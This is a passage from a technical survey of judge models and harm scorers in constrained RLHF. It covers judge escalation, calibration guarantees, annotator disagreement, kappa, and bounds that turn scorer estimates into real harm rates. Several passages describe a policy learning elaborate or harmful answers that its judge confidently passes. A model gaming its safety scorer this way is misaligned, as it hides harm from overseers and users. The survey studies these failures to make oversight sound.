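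How many errors a judge misses also depends on the policy's ability. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026), GPT-4o mini checked school maths solutions without access to the correct answers. It accepted 12% of the wrong solutions from a 0.5B model and 55% of those from a 14B model, presumably because the stronger model's mistakes were harder to spot. A judge that works early in training could therefore miss more errors as the policy improves, although this experiment compared separate models rather than one model at different stages of training.

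On harder maths problems, GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5% of a 7B model's wrong solutions, compared with 42% for GPT-4o mini. But it also rejected some correct ones. Out of every 100 solutions, 39 were wrong and GPT-4.1 rejected 46, about nine of which were correct. If a harm scorer erred this way, its average score would be 0.07 too high, enough to distort a budget of 0.10.

Their results also support using a separate reference judge. When they repeatedly fine-tuned a 7B model on a stronger model's corrections, the checking model estimated that about 3% of delivered answers were wrong, but the real error rate ranged from 14% to 32%. They could detect this gap only because maths problems have known answers.

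### When escalation works

The best case for escalation comes from tasks where the cheap judge is uncertain and the stronger one can work out the answer. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) accepted Jev's confident verdicts on which of two answers was better and sent the rest to GPT-6. They sent GPT-6 31% of 1,610 new pairs. The combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much.

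Jev did worst on maths, code and logic, where a judge has to derive the answer, and its confidence was usually lower there. In cases where Jev's confidence was at least 0.9, it was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6 was right 94.4% of the time, so sending those cases to GPT-6 as well would not have improved accuracy on average. Escalating only the less confident cases can save a lot of money, but it leaves the mistakes among the confident verdicts, which fits the evidence about shared errors.

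The savings shrink when the tasks are difficult. On two new sets of problems where Jev trailed GPT-6 by 14 points, the combination matched GPT-6 only by sending 74% of the pairs to GPT-6. Jev's confidence also predicted its errors less well when the wrong answer was written more elaborately. This is a concern in training because a policy may learn to write elaborate answers if they earn more reward.

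Low confidence can mean that a case is ambiguous or that the scorer has seen nothing like it. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, separate the two. People may disagree about which answer is better, and a stronger judge can't do much about that. The reward model may also lack similar training examples, in which case a stronger judge could help. Their reward model compares two answers and returns

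predicted difference = g / u

where g is the model's raw estimate and u is at least 1 and grows with the pair's distance from the training data. If g is 2 and u is 1.4, the probability that the first answer is better drops from 0.88 to 0.81. Pairs with a high u go to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, however large g is. In principle this can catch a confident mistake on unfamiliar text, which Jev's kind of confidence can't do.

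They compared this with sending the same number of pairs at random. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences:

| Pairs sent | All pairs, by u | All pairs, at random | Safety pairs, by u | Safety pairs, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 89.8% | 89.5% |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 90.0% | 91.6% |
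| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 91.1% | 91.1% |

Selecting comparisons by uncertainty clearly helped overall, but not on safety, where DeepSeek-R1 was only 1.7 points better than the reward model and so could improve the results little. The gain also led to only a small improvement in a trained policy. With 18% of comparisons sent to DeepSeek-R1, the policy won 29.8% of the time on Arena-Hard, a test of chat quality, against 28.1% without the judge.

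The method depends on the reward model's errors being on unfamiliar pairs and on the strong judge being right about those pairs. The researchers explicitly assume that the judge is right, and they treat any clear verdict from DeepSeek-R1 as almost certain. Like other models trained only on comparisons, the reward model can't supply the average cost that a budget requires.

### A guarantee of agreement with people

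*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tests verdicts against human labels instead of assuming that the stronger judge is right. Trainers choose a limit α on how often accepted verdicts may disagree with people, and a small allowed probability δ of exceeding it. People then label a calibration set of answer pairs.

The method starts with a very strict confidence threshold and lowers it gradually. At each step, it counts the disagreements among the confident verdicts and calculates an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. It stops before the bound exceeds α. If 20 of 200 confident verdicts disagree with people, the observed rate is 10%, but with δ = 0.1 the bound is about 13%, so the threshold would pass with α = 0.15 and fail with α = 0.10.

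The stronger judge goes through the same procedure, using only the pairs that the cheaper judge left undecided. If no judge is confident enough, the method returns no verdict. In tests on users' comparisons of chatbots, with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.1, the method met the limit in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. It gave a verdict on 63% of pairs, and GPT-4 supplied only 17.5% of those verdicts. When GPT-4 judged every pair, it agreed with people about 78% of the time.

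The guarantee holds if the calibration pairs are a random sample of the kind of pairs the judges will be given later. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this condition by calibrating on some chatbots' answers and testing on others'. The method still met its limit in more than 90% of splits. But none of those chatbots had been trained on the judges' scores, as a policy would be, so the test doesn't show that a threshold would hold throughout training.

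Even when the condition is met, a judge can agree with people on most answers and still miss a worrying share of the harmful ones. Jev was confident on about 1,297 of the WildGuardTest answers, and its only errors there were the 30 misses. It therefore agreed with people on 97.7% of those answers while passing 11% of the harmful answers. Trainers who want to limit misses would have to calibrate on harmful answers alone. They would also have to decide how to count outputs that receive no verdict, because leaving them out could bias the average cost.

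### Checking again after an update

Commercial judges change versions, sometimes in the middle of a project. When Jev moved from version 1.13.0 to 1.14.0, *Jev-as-a-Reward* rescored 4,324 labelled answers for $0.14. The new version had 29 confident misses instead of 30 and still no confident false alarms. The paper kept the threshold of 0.93 because it still satisfied the original rule. Choosing a new threshold from the 100 calibration answers would have lowered it to 0.86 because of one or two answers, which is too little evidence for loosening a safety check.

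They recommend repeating these checks after the judge is updated and also running some training with the new version, since a fixed set of answers can't show what a policy will learn to exploit. If trainers switch to a different judge, they should repeat everything, including the human audit.

Other updates have gone less smoothly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen version was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific rationale for each.

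Zhang and Yang distinguish three ways a new version of a judge can change the harm scores, each of which would affect a cost budget differently. If every score rises by the same amount, trainers only have to refit the correction to the average. If the order of the outputs changes, no conversion of the old scores can reproduce the new ones, so trainers have to score the outputs again. If the new version gives nearly every output the same score, trainers shouldn't use it. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 calls on a fixed set of examples are enough to tell which change has happened.

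Fixed human-labelled examples are useful here because, as *Who Drifted* (2026) explains, their scores can change only if the judge does. They can't reveal every loss of accuracy, though. *PromptOps* (2026) notes that even without an update, a judge can drift from human judgment if the cases it receives change, as they do during training.

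## Do human labels supply a true cost?

People often disagree about harm, yet most tests of harm scorers treat human labels as the correct answer. In the audit for *Jev-as-a-Reward*, two annotators answered the question "Is the response harmful?" and agreed only a little more often than chance. Han avoided such conflicts by using a single annotator. When two people label the same response differently, it isn't clear which label, if either, is the true cost.

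### Three reasons for disagreement

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates three causes of disagreement among annotators. They may misread the task or work carelessly, the rule may be unclear, or they may understand the rule and still disagree about what is harmful.

Suppose ten people label the earlier answer to the ignition request that only names a type of igniter, and four of them call it harmful. Any of the three causes could produce this split, so trainers need other evidence to tell them apart:

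| Cause | What else the data would show | What more labels would do |
|---|---|---|
| Careless labelling | The same four people also make mistakes on easy answers, or change their minds when they see this one again | Make a majority vote more reliable |
| Unclear rule | People are consistent, but split on every answer that names a part without explaining its use | Measure the split more precisely |
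| Different values | The split remains after trainers clarify the rule, and may follow age, culture or experience | Show each group's view more clearly |

More labels can therefore correct only careless mistakes, and only if those mistakes are independent. If each person is wrong 20% of the time, a majority vote of five people is wrong about 6% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven about 1%. But the average label for a harmless answer would still be about 0.20 after a thousand people had judged it, so trainers who use that average as the cost would keep the error.

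Mistaken labels can also make a good judge look worse than it is. Li and colleagues rechecked some of the labels in a test of whether answers contained made-up facts, and replaced 28 of the test's 240 labels. Jev's measured accuracy rose from 87.5% to 95.8% and GPT-6's from 86.7% to 98.3%, putting GPT-6 ahead. The researchers didn't choose the rechecked labels at random, so other datasets may contain fewer errors.

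Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that an unclear rule is often hard to distinguish from a difference in values. For example, to decide whether naming an igniter counts as harmful help, trainers have to decide how much risk they will accept to help fireworks technicians.

### The DICES conversations

Most safety datasets have only a few labels per item, too few to study disagreement closely. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the US, from a range of ages and ethnic groups, rate the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Each rater answered 16 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply, and any "yes" counted as a rating of unsafe. The researchers removed 19 raters for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 raters judged replies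 safe just over 60% of the time, unsafe 33% of the time and were unsure 6% of the time.

Safety experts also labelled the conversations, and their labels differed from the raters' majority on 34% of them. The experts chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe" in 30% of conversations, and the opposite happened in 4%. The measured rate of unsafe replies is 26 percentage points higher with the experts' labels. A scorer's error of 16 points was enough to make Han's refusal budget impossible to meet, so the choice of labellers can matter more than the scorer's bias.

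Agreement within groups also varied, with White raters agreeing with each other most on two measures and Latine raters on a third. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), a companion analysis, found that race, gender and age affect ratings in combination, and that their effects depend on the conversation's content. Trainers therefore can't correct for a group's views by adding a fixed amount to its ratings.

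Aroyo and colleagues say that they can't fully separate sincere disagreement from error. Oesterling and colleagues later tried to do this by fitting a short list of readable rules to each rater's labels and comparing it with rules fitted to the experts' labels. They found examples of all three causes:

- **Misreading the task:** Some raters marked a safe reply as unsafe because the user had written something harmful.
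- **An unclear rule:** Some objected when the chatbot changed the subject or asked a follow-up question instead of refusing. The experts accepted such replies, but the policy didn't clearly cover them.
- **Different values:** A user claimed that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot eventually asked, "Have you seen Mount Everest?" Millennials judged this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

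The fitted rules show what raters disagree about but not why, so the Everest example could also result from an unclear rule. The analysis appears to use all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues removed, so it may overstate how common misreading was. But removing fast or repetitive raters wouldn't exclude someone who carefully answers the wrong question.

### Cohen's kappa

Two people who call almost everything safe will agree most of the time, even if they never agree on which answers are harmful. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the share of answers on which they agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance given how often each uses each label, then

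κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Suppose a person and a judge model each call 50 of 1,000 answers harmful, but only 10 of these are the same answers:

| | Judge: harmful | Judge: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Person: harmful** | 10 | 40 |
| **Person: safe** | 40 | 910 |

The judge and the person agree on 92% of answers. Each labels 5% of answers harmful, so chance would give an agreement of 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / 0.095, or only about 0.16. The judge misses 40 of the 50 answers that the person considers harmful.

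*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure in a pilot with 54 items. A judge agreed with the human labels for safety risk 72.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.14, and found none of the 11 items labeled as a risk. Always giving the most common label would have produced 79.6% agreement.

For a budget, though, kappa isn't enough. In the invented example, the judge's mean bias is zero because its misses and false alarms cancel out. The average cost is right, but most of the penalty falls on the wrong answers. The opposite can also happen, as in *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), which compared Claude Sonnet 3.5 with a human annotator on answers from AI agents with and without a memory of earlier tasks. The last two columns follow from its counts:

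| Answers | Both unsafe | Only person | Only judge | Both safe | Kappa | Mean bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 79 | 4 | 35 | 737 | 0.78 | +0.04 |
| With memory | 175 | 2 | 112 | 566 | 0.67 | +0.13 |

On the answers with memory, the judge overestimated the unsafe rate by 13 percentage points, more than a budget of 0.10 allows in total, even though researchers usually call a kappa of 0.67 substantial agreement.

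*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* argues that kappa tends to understate agreement on rare categories. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that another statistic, AC1, depends much less on how common each category is. But AC1 would be 0.91 in the invented example, even though the judge missed 80% of the harm. Trainers are better off with the four counts themselves, which show misses and false alarms separately.

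### How well judge models agree with people

Judge models can agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, which is close to the most one can expect of a judge if people are the standard. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), annotators and a judge model decided whether responses broke rules in a written rubric. Kappa was 0.71 between judge and annotators and 0.76 between annotators. *Chain of Risk* (2026) found kappas of 0.74 and 0.68, respectively, for final responses in a sample of 80 items that also included reasoning traces.

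However, agreement can be lower than these averages on some criteria or types of prompt. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared the majority vote of three models with clinicians' consensus on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Kappa was 0.74 overall but ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 across the criteria. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a test in South Asian languages, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.71 on harmful instructions but 0.56 on ambiguous prompts.

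Judges also disagree with each other on difficult material. Three automated judges in *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) had kappas between 0.47 and 0.66, although their results showed similar trends when averaged over many answers. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), models are better at recognising explicit violence than unsafe financial advice. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label BeaverTails answers about drugs and weapons, and pairs of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the answers.

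Some of this disagreement comes from the material rather than the judges. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used two people's labels to sort texts into clear and ambiguous ones, then compared language models with a third person. The models agreed with that person much less often on texts the first two had labeled differently. A stronger judge can't fix this unless someone first decides what the label should be.

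Kappa also depends on the share of test answers that are harmful. A judge that is right on 87% of both harmful and harmless answers has a kappa of 0.74 if half the answers are harmful. If only 5% are harmful, as might happen late in training, its kappa drops to 0.35 and it reports a harm rate of 17%. Kappa can also be low when harmless answers are rare. Judges in *MHSafeEval* (2026) flagged 92% to 95% of the counselling replies that experts considered harmful, but kappa was below 0.39, probably because most of the sample was harmful.

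*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most worrying result for training. Judges usually agree well with people on fixed test sets, but on 6,442 human-verified samples from attacks on language models, they did only slightly better than chance on average. Training also produces answers unlike those in a fixed test, though it doesn't attack a judge in the same way.

### The labelling rule is a choice

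Even perfect agreement would only mean that people had applied the same rule. Trainers can define harm in at least three ways:

- **By the output alone:** An answer is harmful if anyone could use its contents to do harm, as under the rule in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*.
- **By the user's intent:** The same answer is harmful for a thief but harmless for a locksmith.
- **By its practical effect:** An answer is harmful if it makes a harmful act materially easier, as in the policy that Yuan and colleagues describe.

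Suppose people ask how thieves steal cars. One answer gives a broad overview of common methods, and another gives detailed instructions for a particular model. Some users are worried owners, and others say they plan to steal a car. The rules give these costs:

| Rule | Overview, owner | Overview, thief | Instructions, owner | Instructions, thief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
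| Intent | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Practical effect | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If a policy's last 100 answers fall into these four columns 80, 5, 12 and 3 times, its harm rate is 100%, 8% or 15%, depending on the rule. It meets a budget of 0.10 only if trainers judge intent. OpenAI's policy combines two of the rules, because the model should also refuse when a user clearly states a harmful aim. Combining them would raise the rate from 15% to 20%.

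Judging the output alone is the easiest rule to apply, but it penalises a lot of harmless help. Judging intent seems fairer, but users can lie and annotators have to guess. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people infer the intent behind 1,275 prompts that a classifier had found difficult. Agreement between annotators on whether a prompt was safe or harmful had a kappa of 0.55. Their labels matched the original ones in WildGuardMix, a widely used safety dataset, on only 72% of prompts, and most of the conflicts involved prompts written to disguise their purpose. These labels are for requests rather than answers. The prompts were also deliberately hard, so agreement on ordinary requests should be higher.

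Judging practical effect comes closest to what trainers usually care about. It is also hard, because the annotator has to know whether the instructions would work and what the user could easily find elsewhere. Judge models may struggle with it too. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026), annotators treated discussion of a risk as safe unless the answer recommended or normalised the dangerous action, but the automated judges systematically failed to make this distinction.

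### One written standard

Trainers can define the true cost as the label that a trained person would give under a detailed written rule. Under this definition, when labelers disagree, someone has made a mistake or the rule needs to be improved.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, tested how much written rules help. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups, all of which labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

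| Instructions | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa extends the same idea to more than two raters. The detailed guidelines greatly improved agreement, but the short definition didn't improve it. Annotators who are asked whether an answer is "harmful" and given only a one-sentence explanation may therefore report little more than their personal opinions.

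Written rules don't always work this well. In *BabelSafe* (2026), annotators received the relevant safety rule for each item, but their labels matched the dataset's only 81.6% of the time. A language model produced the dataset's labels, so some of the mismatches may be the model's mistakes.

Rules can also conflict. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. A list of possible diseases may be accurate but frightening, while telling the user to relax avoids anxiety but could delay treatment. Annotators have to choose which principle matters more, and a label doesn't record their reasons. The paper found that annotators of two widely used preference datasets, including PKU-SafeRLHF from the Safe RLHF project, had a great deal of this discretion and often used it arbitrarily.

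The best argument for a written standard is that outsiders can read it and object to it. But the standard makes one set of values official, and high agreement among trained annotators doesn't show that other people would accept those values.

### Separate limits for separate groups

Trainers could instead keep each group's judgments separate and set a limit for each. Suppose 90% of raters belong to group A and 10% to group B, and the policy writes only one kind of answer, which 4% of A and 60% of B consider harmful. The overall rate is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.096, which meets a limit of 0.10. A majority vote would label every answer safe. If group B had its own limit of 0.10, the policy would fail it with a rate of 0.60.

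Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, work out the mathematics of such a limit. Both the main population and a protected group compare the same pairs of answers, and a separate Bradley–Terry reward is fitted to each group's choices. The problem is then:

maximise E[r₁] − η KL(π, π₀) subject to E[r₂] ≥ J

Here r₁ is the main population's reward, r₂ is the protected group's, and J is the lowest average reward the group should receive. The starting policy is π₀, and η is the weight on the KL penalty. This is the usual cost constraint, with −r₂ as the cost and −J as its limit.

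For a fixed multiplier λ, the best policy has a simple form:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp((r₁ + λr₂) / η)

A higher λ raises the probability of the answers that the protected group prefers. With several protected groups, each has its own reward, minimum and multiplier.

The minimum J has the same problem as any budget on a score learned only from comparisons, which is that nothing fixes the score's zero point. Latham and Moharrami suggest instead requiring the group's average score to rise by a set amount over the starting policy. The zero point then doesn't matter, but a large improvement on a bad policy may still not be good enough. As with any limit on an average, the group could also still receive some very bad answers.

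Their experiment tests the method on PKU-SafeRLHF, not on real groups, with safety as r₁ and helpfulness as r₂. The policy only chooses between two stored answers to each prompt. On new prompts, the average helpfulness score was −0.63, just above the required minimum of −0.65. This shows that the algorithm can meet a limit on a learned score, but not that a protected group would be more satisfied with the answers.

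Separate limits can also be impossible to meet together. One group might consider any evasive reply to a flat-Earth claim harmful, while another might object to any direct correction. If no policy satisfies both limits, trainers have to decide whose limit to relax.

Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding minority groups' rules to the majority's, so that an answer counts as unsafe if any group objects. This protects more people but could cause a lot of over-refusal. If five groups each objected to a different 5% of harmless answers, the combined rule would flag 25% of them.

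The better approach probably depends on the kind of harm. Röttger and colleagues cite a study of eight countries in which people everywhere considered support for mass murder and human trafficking very harmful, but differed widely over sexually explicit language. A detailed written standard may be enough for help with violence, because people mostly need to agree on what counts as help. Separate limits make more sense for sexual or offensive content, but they require many labels from every group. With 20 raters from a group, an estimate that 30% of its members object to an answer has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

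## What a guarantee means when the cost is an estimate

Once trainers have decided whose labels count as the true cost, they may still want assurance that the finished policy meets its budget. Several methods offer a theorem for this, but the cost in these theorems is the scorer's estimate, so a policy can meet the budget by that estimate and still cause too much harm.

### A safety test before release

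*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* adds a final test to Safe RLHF. The method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside before training. The trained policy answers them, the cost model scores the answers, and a t-test gives an upper bound on the average cost:

U = C̄ + t s / √m

C̄ is the average score, s is the standard deviation, m is the number of answers, and t comes from Student's t distribution for a chosen error probability δ. The method returns the policy if U is within the budget and "No Solution Found" otherwise.

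The theorem guarantees that the method has at most a δ chance of returning a policy whose average cost exceeds the budget. Returning no policy counts as success. The proof assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, which is reasonable for thousands of answers, and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts.

With 4,000 answers and δ = 0.1, t is 1.28. The policy from the constrained DPO study has an average cost of −0.58 and a standard deviation of 16.70. The upper bound on its average cost is therefore −0.24, so it passes with a budget of 0. But if its costs were normally distributed, about 49% of its answers would have a cost above 0.

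The guarantee also covers only one test. If trainers retrain and retest after each failure, each unsafe policy has up to a 10% chance of passing. After seven attempts, the chance that at least one unsafe policy passes could be as high as 52%.

### Training below the budget

A policy exactly at the budget would fail this test 90% of the time, so HC-RLHF trains under a deliberately pessimistic limit:

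C̄ + K s ≤ d, with K = 4t_B / √B + 2t_m / √m

B is the batch size, t_B and t_m are the t values for samples of size B and m, and the researchers chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. For a batch of 128 and 4,000 test answers, K is about 0.5. If the costs have a standard deviation of 10, the training target is an average cost about 5 below the budget, although the final test requires a margin of only 0.2. Much of the method's benefit could therefore come from a stricter budget, which trainers could also use with ordinary Safe RLHF.

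Penalising the spread also limits how far very safe answers can offset dangerous ones. If the average is −5 in this example, lowering an answer's cost below −25 no longer helps, because it widens the spread too much.

The researchers trained Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, using the BeaverTails comparisons for the reward and cost models. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4o mini preferred the HC-RLHF version of Llama to the Safe RLHF version by 55 to 30 for helpfulness and 46 to 29 for harmlessness, with ties on the rest. The harmlessness result could be due to chance.

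To check the guarantee, they trained the 1.5B model 30 times on samples of 1,000 prompts, with a budget of 0 and δ = 0.1. Every policy passed the test, and none exceeded the budget on a larger held-out set. Zero failures in 30 runs is still compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%, and the runs didn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe policy, because none arose. They also trained Llama once at each of five budgets. Both methods met budgets of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12.

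The same cost model scored the answers in training, in the safety test and in these checks. It learned only from comparisons, so its scale has no fixed zero that would give the budget a meaning. The theorem holds under its assumptions, but it bounds an average score, and nobody has established how that score relates to harm.

### A limit on the whole distribution of costs

A limit on the average can hide a few terrible answers. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, from the same research group, instead compare the trained policy's whole range of costs with that of the starting policy. Let Q(q) be the cost that a share q of the trained policy's answers don't exceed, and Q₀(q) the same for the starting policy. Their method, RAD, requires

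∫ w(q) max(Q₀(q) − Q(q), 0) dq ≥ κ

The weights w(q) determine which part of the distribution matters most. Equal weights count all answers, while a weighting called CVaR can count only the worst tenth. κ is the total improvement required.

The formula counts improvements but ignores deterioration. Take two invented policies:

| Policy | Cost of 90% of answers | Cost of the worst 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
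| Starting | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Trained | −20 | 40 | −14 |

With equal weights, the improvement is 0.9 × 20 = 18, which satisfies κ = 10 even though the worst answers have become much worse. The theorem guarantees that the weighted cost falls by at least κ minus the weighted deterioration, so the full reduction of κ is certain only if no part of the distribution gets worse. The paper reports that deterioration typically approaches zero near the end of training, but the constraint doesn't enforce this. A constraint that counted only the worst tenth would reject the trained policy in the table.

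The researchers tested seven weightings on Qwen2.5-3B, with κ = 10 for RAD and a budget of −10 for Safe RLHF. The cost model judged the share of safe answers, and GPT-4o mini compared answers to HarmBench prompts, which played no part in training. These are averages over three runs:

| Policy | Safe, by the cost model | HarmBench wins over Safe RLHF | HarmBench losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
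| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, worst tenth | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, weights rising exponentially | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

Five of the seven versions won more often than they lost, though results varied by up to 13 points between runs. The version that counted only the worst tenth had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF and a lower helpfulness score from the reward model. The independent judge's results give some support for weighting the worst answers more heavily, but not for controlling the whole distribution equally.

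Harmful answers that the scorer confidently rates as safe are a more serious problem for this kind of guarantee. If the scorer gives a harmful answer a cost of −15, RAD treats it as one of the safest, so putting more weight on the worst tenth of scores gives that answer less weight, or none.

### A fixed penalty that is large enough

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses a fixed weight λ on the average cost, but only on the part above the budget:

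maximise E[R] − λ max(E[C] − d, 0)

Its theorem guarantees that the best policy for this objective earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the budget and has an average cost of at most d + ε. This holds when λ ≥ R_max / ε, where R_max is an upper bound on the absolute value of the reward. If R_max is 1 and trainers will accept an excess of 0.01, λ must be at least 100.

The proof assumes that the best policy within the budget has a non-negative average reward, but the theorem doesn't include this condition. Suppose every policy within the budget has a reward of −1, and another policy has a reward of 1 but exceeds the budget by 0.15. With R_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, the theorem permits a weight of λ = 10. The over-budget policy then scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which beats −1 even though the policy exceeds the budget by more than ε. Doubling the required weight to 2R_max / ε repairs the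 proof, because no two average rewards can differ by more than 2R_max.

The guarantee also holds only if training finds the best policy, which reinforcement learning can't ensure for a language model. The researchers used a moderate λ without calculating R_max. In one experiment, a λ of 30 moved every plotted answer into the scorer's safe region but made many answers less helpful. Even with rewards between 0 and 1, that λ would guarantee only that the excess is at most 0.033.

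The paper has a similar result for choosing among several sampled answers. If at least one is within the limit, a large enough λ ensures that the chosen answer exceeds the limit by no more than ε. This guarantee is stronger than one about the average because it applies to each chosen answer. But the limit is on the cost the scorer estimates, and in an earlier test people judged 56 of the 898 answers that this scorer passed to be unsafe.

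### Promises about the training process

Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), which gives no reward to answers that fail its judges' checks, has a convergence theorem. After t updates, the gap to the best possible reward and the probability of a violation are each at most a constant divided by some power of t. The theorem assumes that the best policy never violates a constraint, along with other technical conditions.

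The violation rate should therefore approach zero with enough training, but the theorem gives neither the constant nor the power, so trainers can't calculate the rate after 600 updates. The theorem also defines a violation by the real requirement, whereas the algorithm receives only the judges' verdicts. If the judges are imperfect, the theorem could at most guarantee that answers they reject will disappear. Harmful answers they accept could remain or become more common.

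*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the model's weights unchanged and uses a multiplier to choose among its answers. Raising the multiplier never raises the expected cost of the ideal policy, so a simple search on a calibration set can find the value that meets the budget. The theorem concerns how accurately a finite calibration set determines this value. It treats the cost model as fixed, so more calibration prompts would reduce sampling error but not the cost model's bias.

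### From the scorer's cost to real harm

To turn any of these promises into one about harm, trainers have to subtract the scorer's mean bias b from its average ĥ. For a scorer that returns verdicts or probabilities, this gives the rate of harm by human labels:

h = ĥ − b

Suppose a theorem guarantees that estimated harm ĥ is at most the budget d, and trainers can show that the scorer underestimates real harm h by at most B. Then h ≤ d + B. If B = 0.03, trainers have to set the budget at 0.07 to keep real harm at or below 0.10. If each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, both hold with a probability of at least 90%.

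B must hold for the final policy, and accuracy on earlier data may not provide this. An appendix to *Certifiable Safe RLHF* allows for imperfect scorers but assumes that their mean squared error is small on the reference policy's answers. Call this error e. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a limit on the bias after training:

|b| ≤ √(e × c)

Here c is how many times more probable training has made an answer, averaged over the trained policy's answers. Suppose the scorer gives one harmful answer a cost of 0 and scores every other answer correctly. If the reference policy writes the harmful answer once in 1,000 times, e is 0.001. If training makes no answer more than four times as probable, the bias is at most 0.063. But if the trained policy always writes the harmful answer, c is 1,000 and the limit is 1, which is the actual size of the bias. The bounds in the appendix contain similar terms,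 so even a very accurate scorer gives little assurance when training changes the policy a lot.

### Correction by precision and recall

A human audit can estimate how much harm the scorer misses. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are really harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the scorer flags. Multiplying the flagged rate by precision gives the harm that the scorer caught, and dividing by recall adds what it missed:

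real rate = flagged rate × precision / recall

In Han's audit, the reference judge flagged 9.9% of answers, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72. The formula gives 0.099 × 0.81 / 0.72 = 0.111, or 11.1%, which matches the annotator's 11.2% apart from rounding. All these figures come from the same labels, so the match isn't independent confirmation. The judge's average would meet a budget of 0.10 even though the real rate is above it.

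Now suppose recall falls during training because the policy learns to write harmful answers that the judge misses. If the flagged rate and precision stay the same, the results per 1,000 answers are:

| Recall | Flagged | Harmful and flagged | Harmful and missed | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 99 | 80 | 31 | 11.1% |
| 0.60 | 99 | 80 | 53 | 13.4% |
| 0.50 | 99 | 80 | 80 | 16.0% |
| 0.36 | 99 | 80 | 143 | 22.3% |

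Anyone using the original audit would calculate 11.1% in every row. They couldn't detect the change from the flagged rate or by checking only flagged answers, because the new harm is among the answers that passed.

Precision also falls when harm becomes rarer. Suppose only 3% of a later policy's answers are harmful. The judge would flag about 4.2%, and correcting that figure with the old precision and recall would give 4.7%. The correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses the false-alarm rate instead of precision and recovers the 3%.

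That paper also proposes a way to divide the labels between harmful and harmless answers that narrows the confidence interval. With the audit's figures, an error of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate shifts the estimate by about 1.3 points, while the same error in recall shifts it by 0.16 points. Trainers therefore need plenty of harmless answers in the sample. Recall can still cause the larger error if it falls by tens of points during training.

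### When the labels come from another model

Using an old audit for a new policy is risky. Fiedler tested a similar shortcut on biology questions, using labeled answers from one language model to correct a judge's scores for two. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen2.5. The raw scores from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. A correction that used labeled answers from each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

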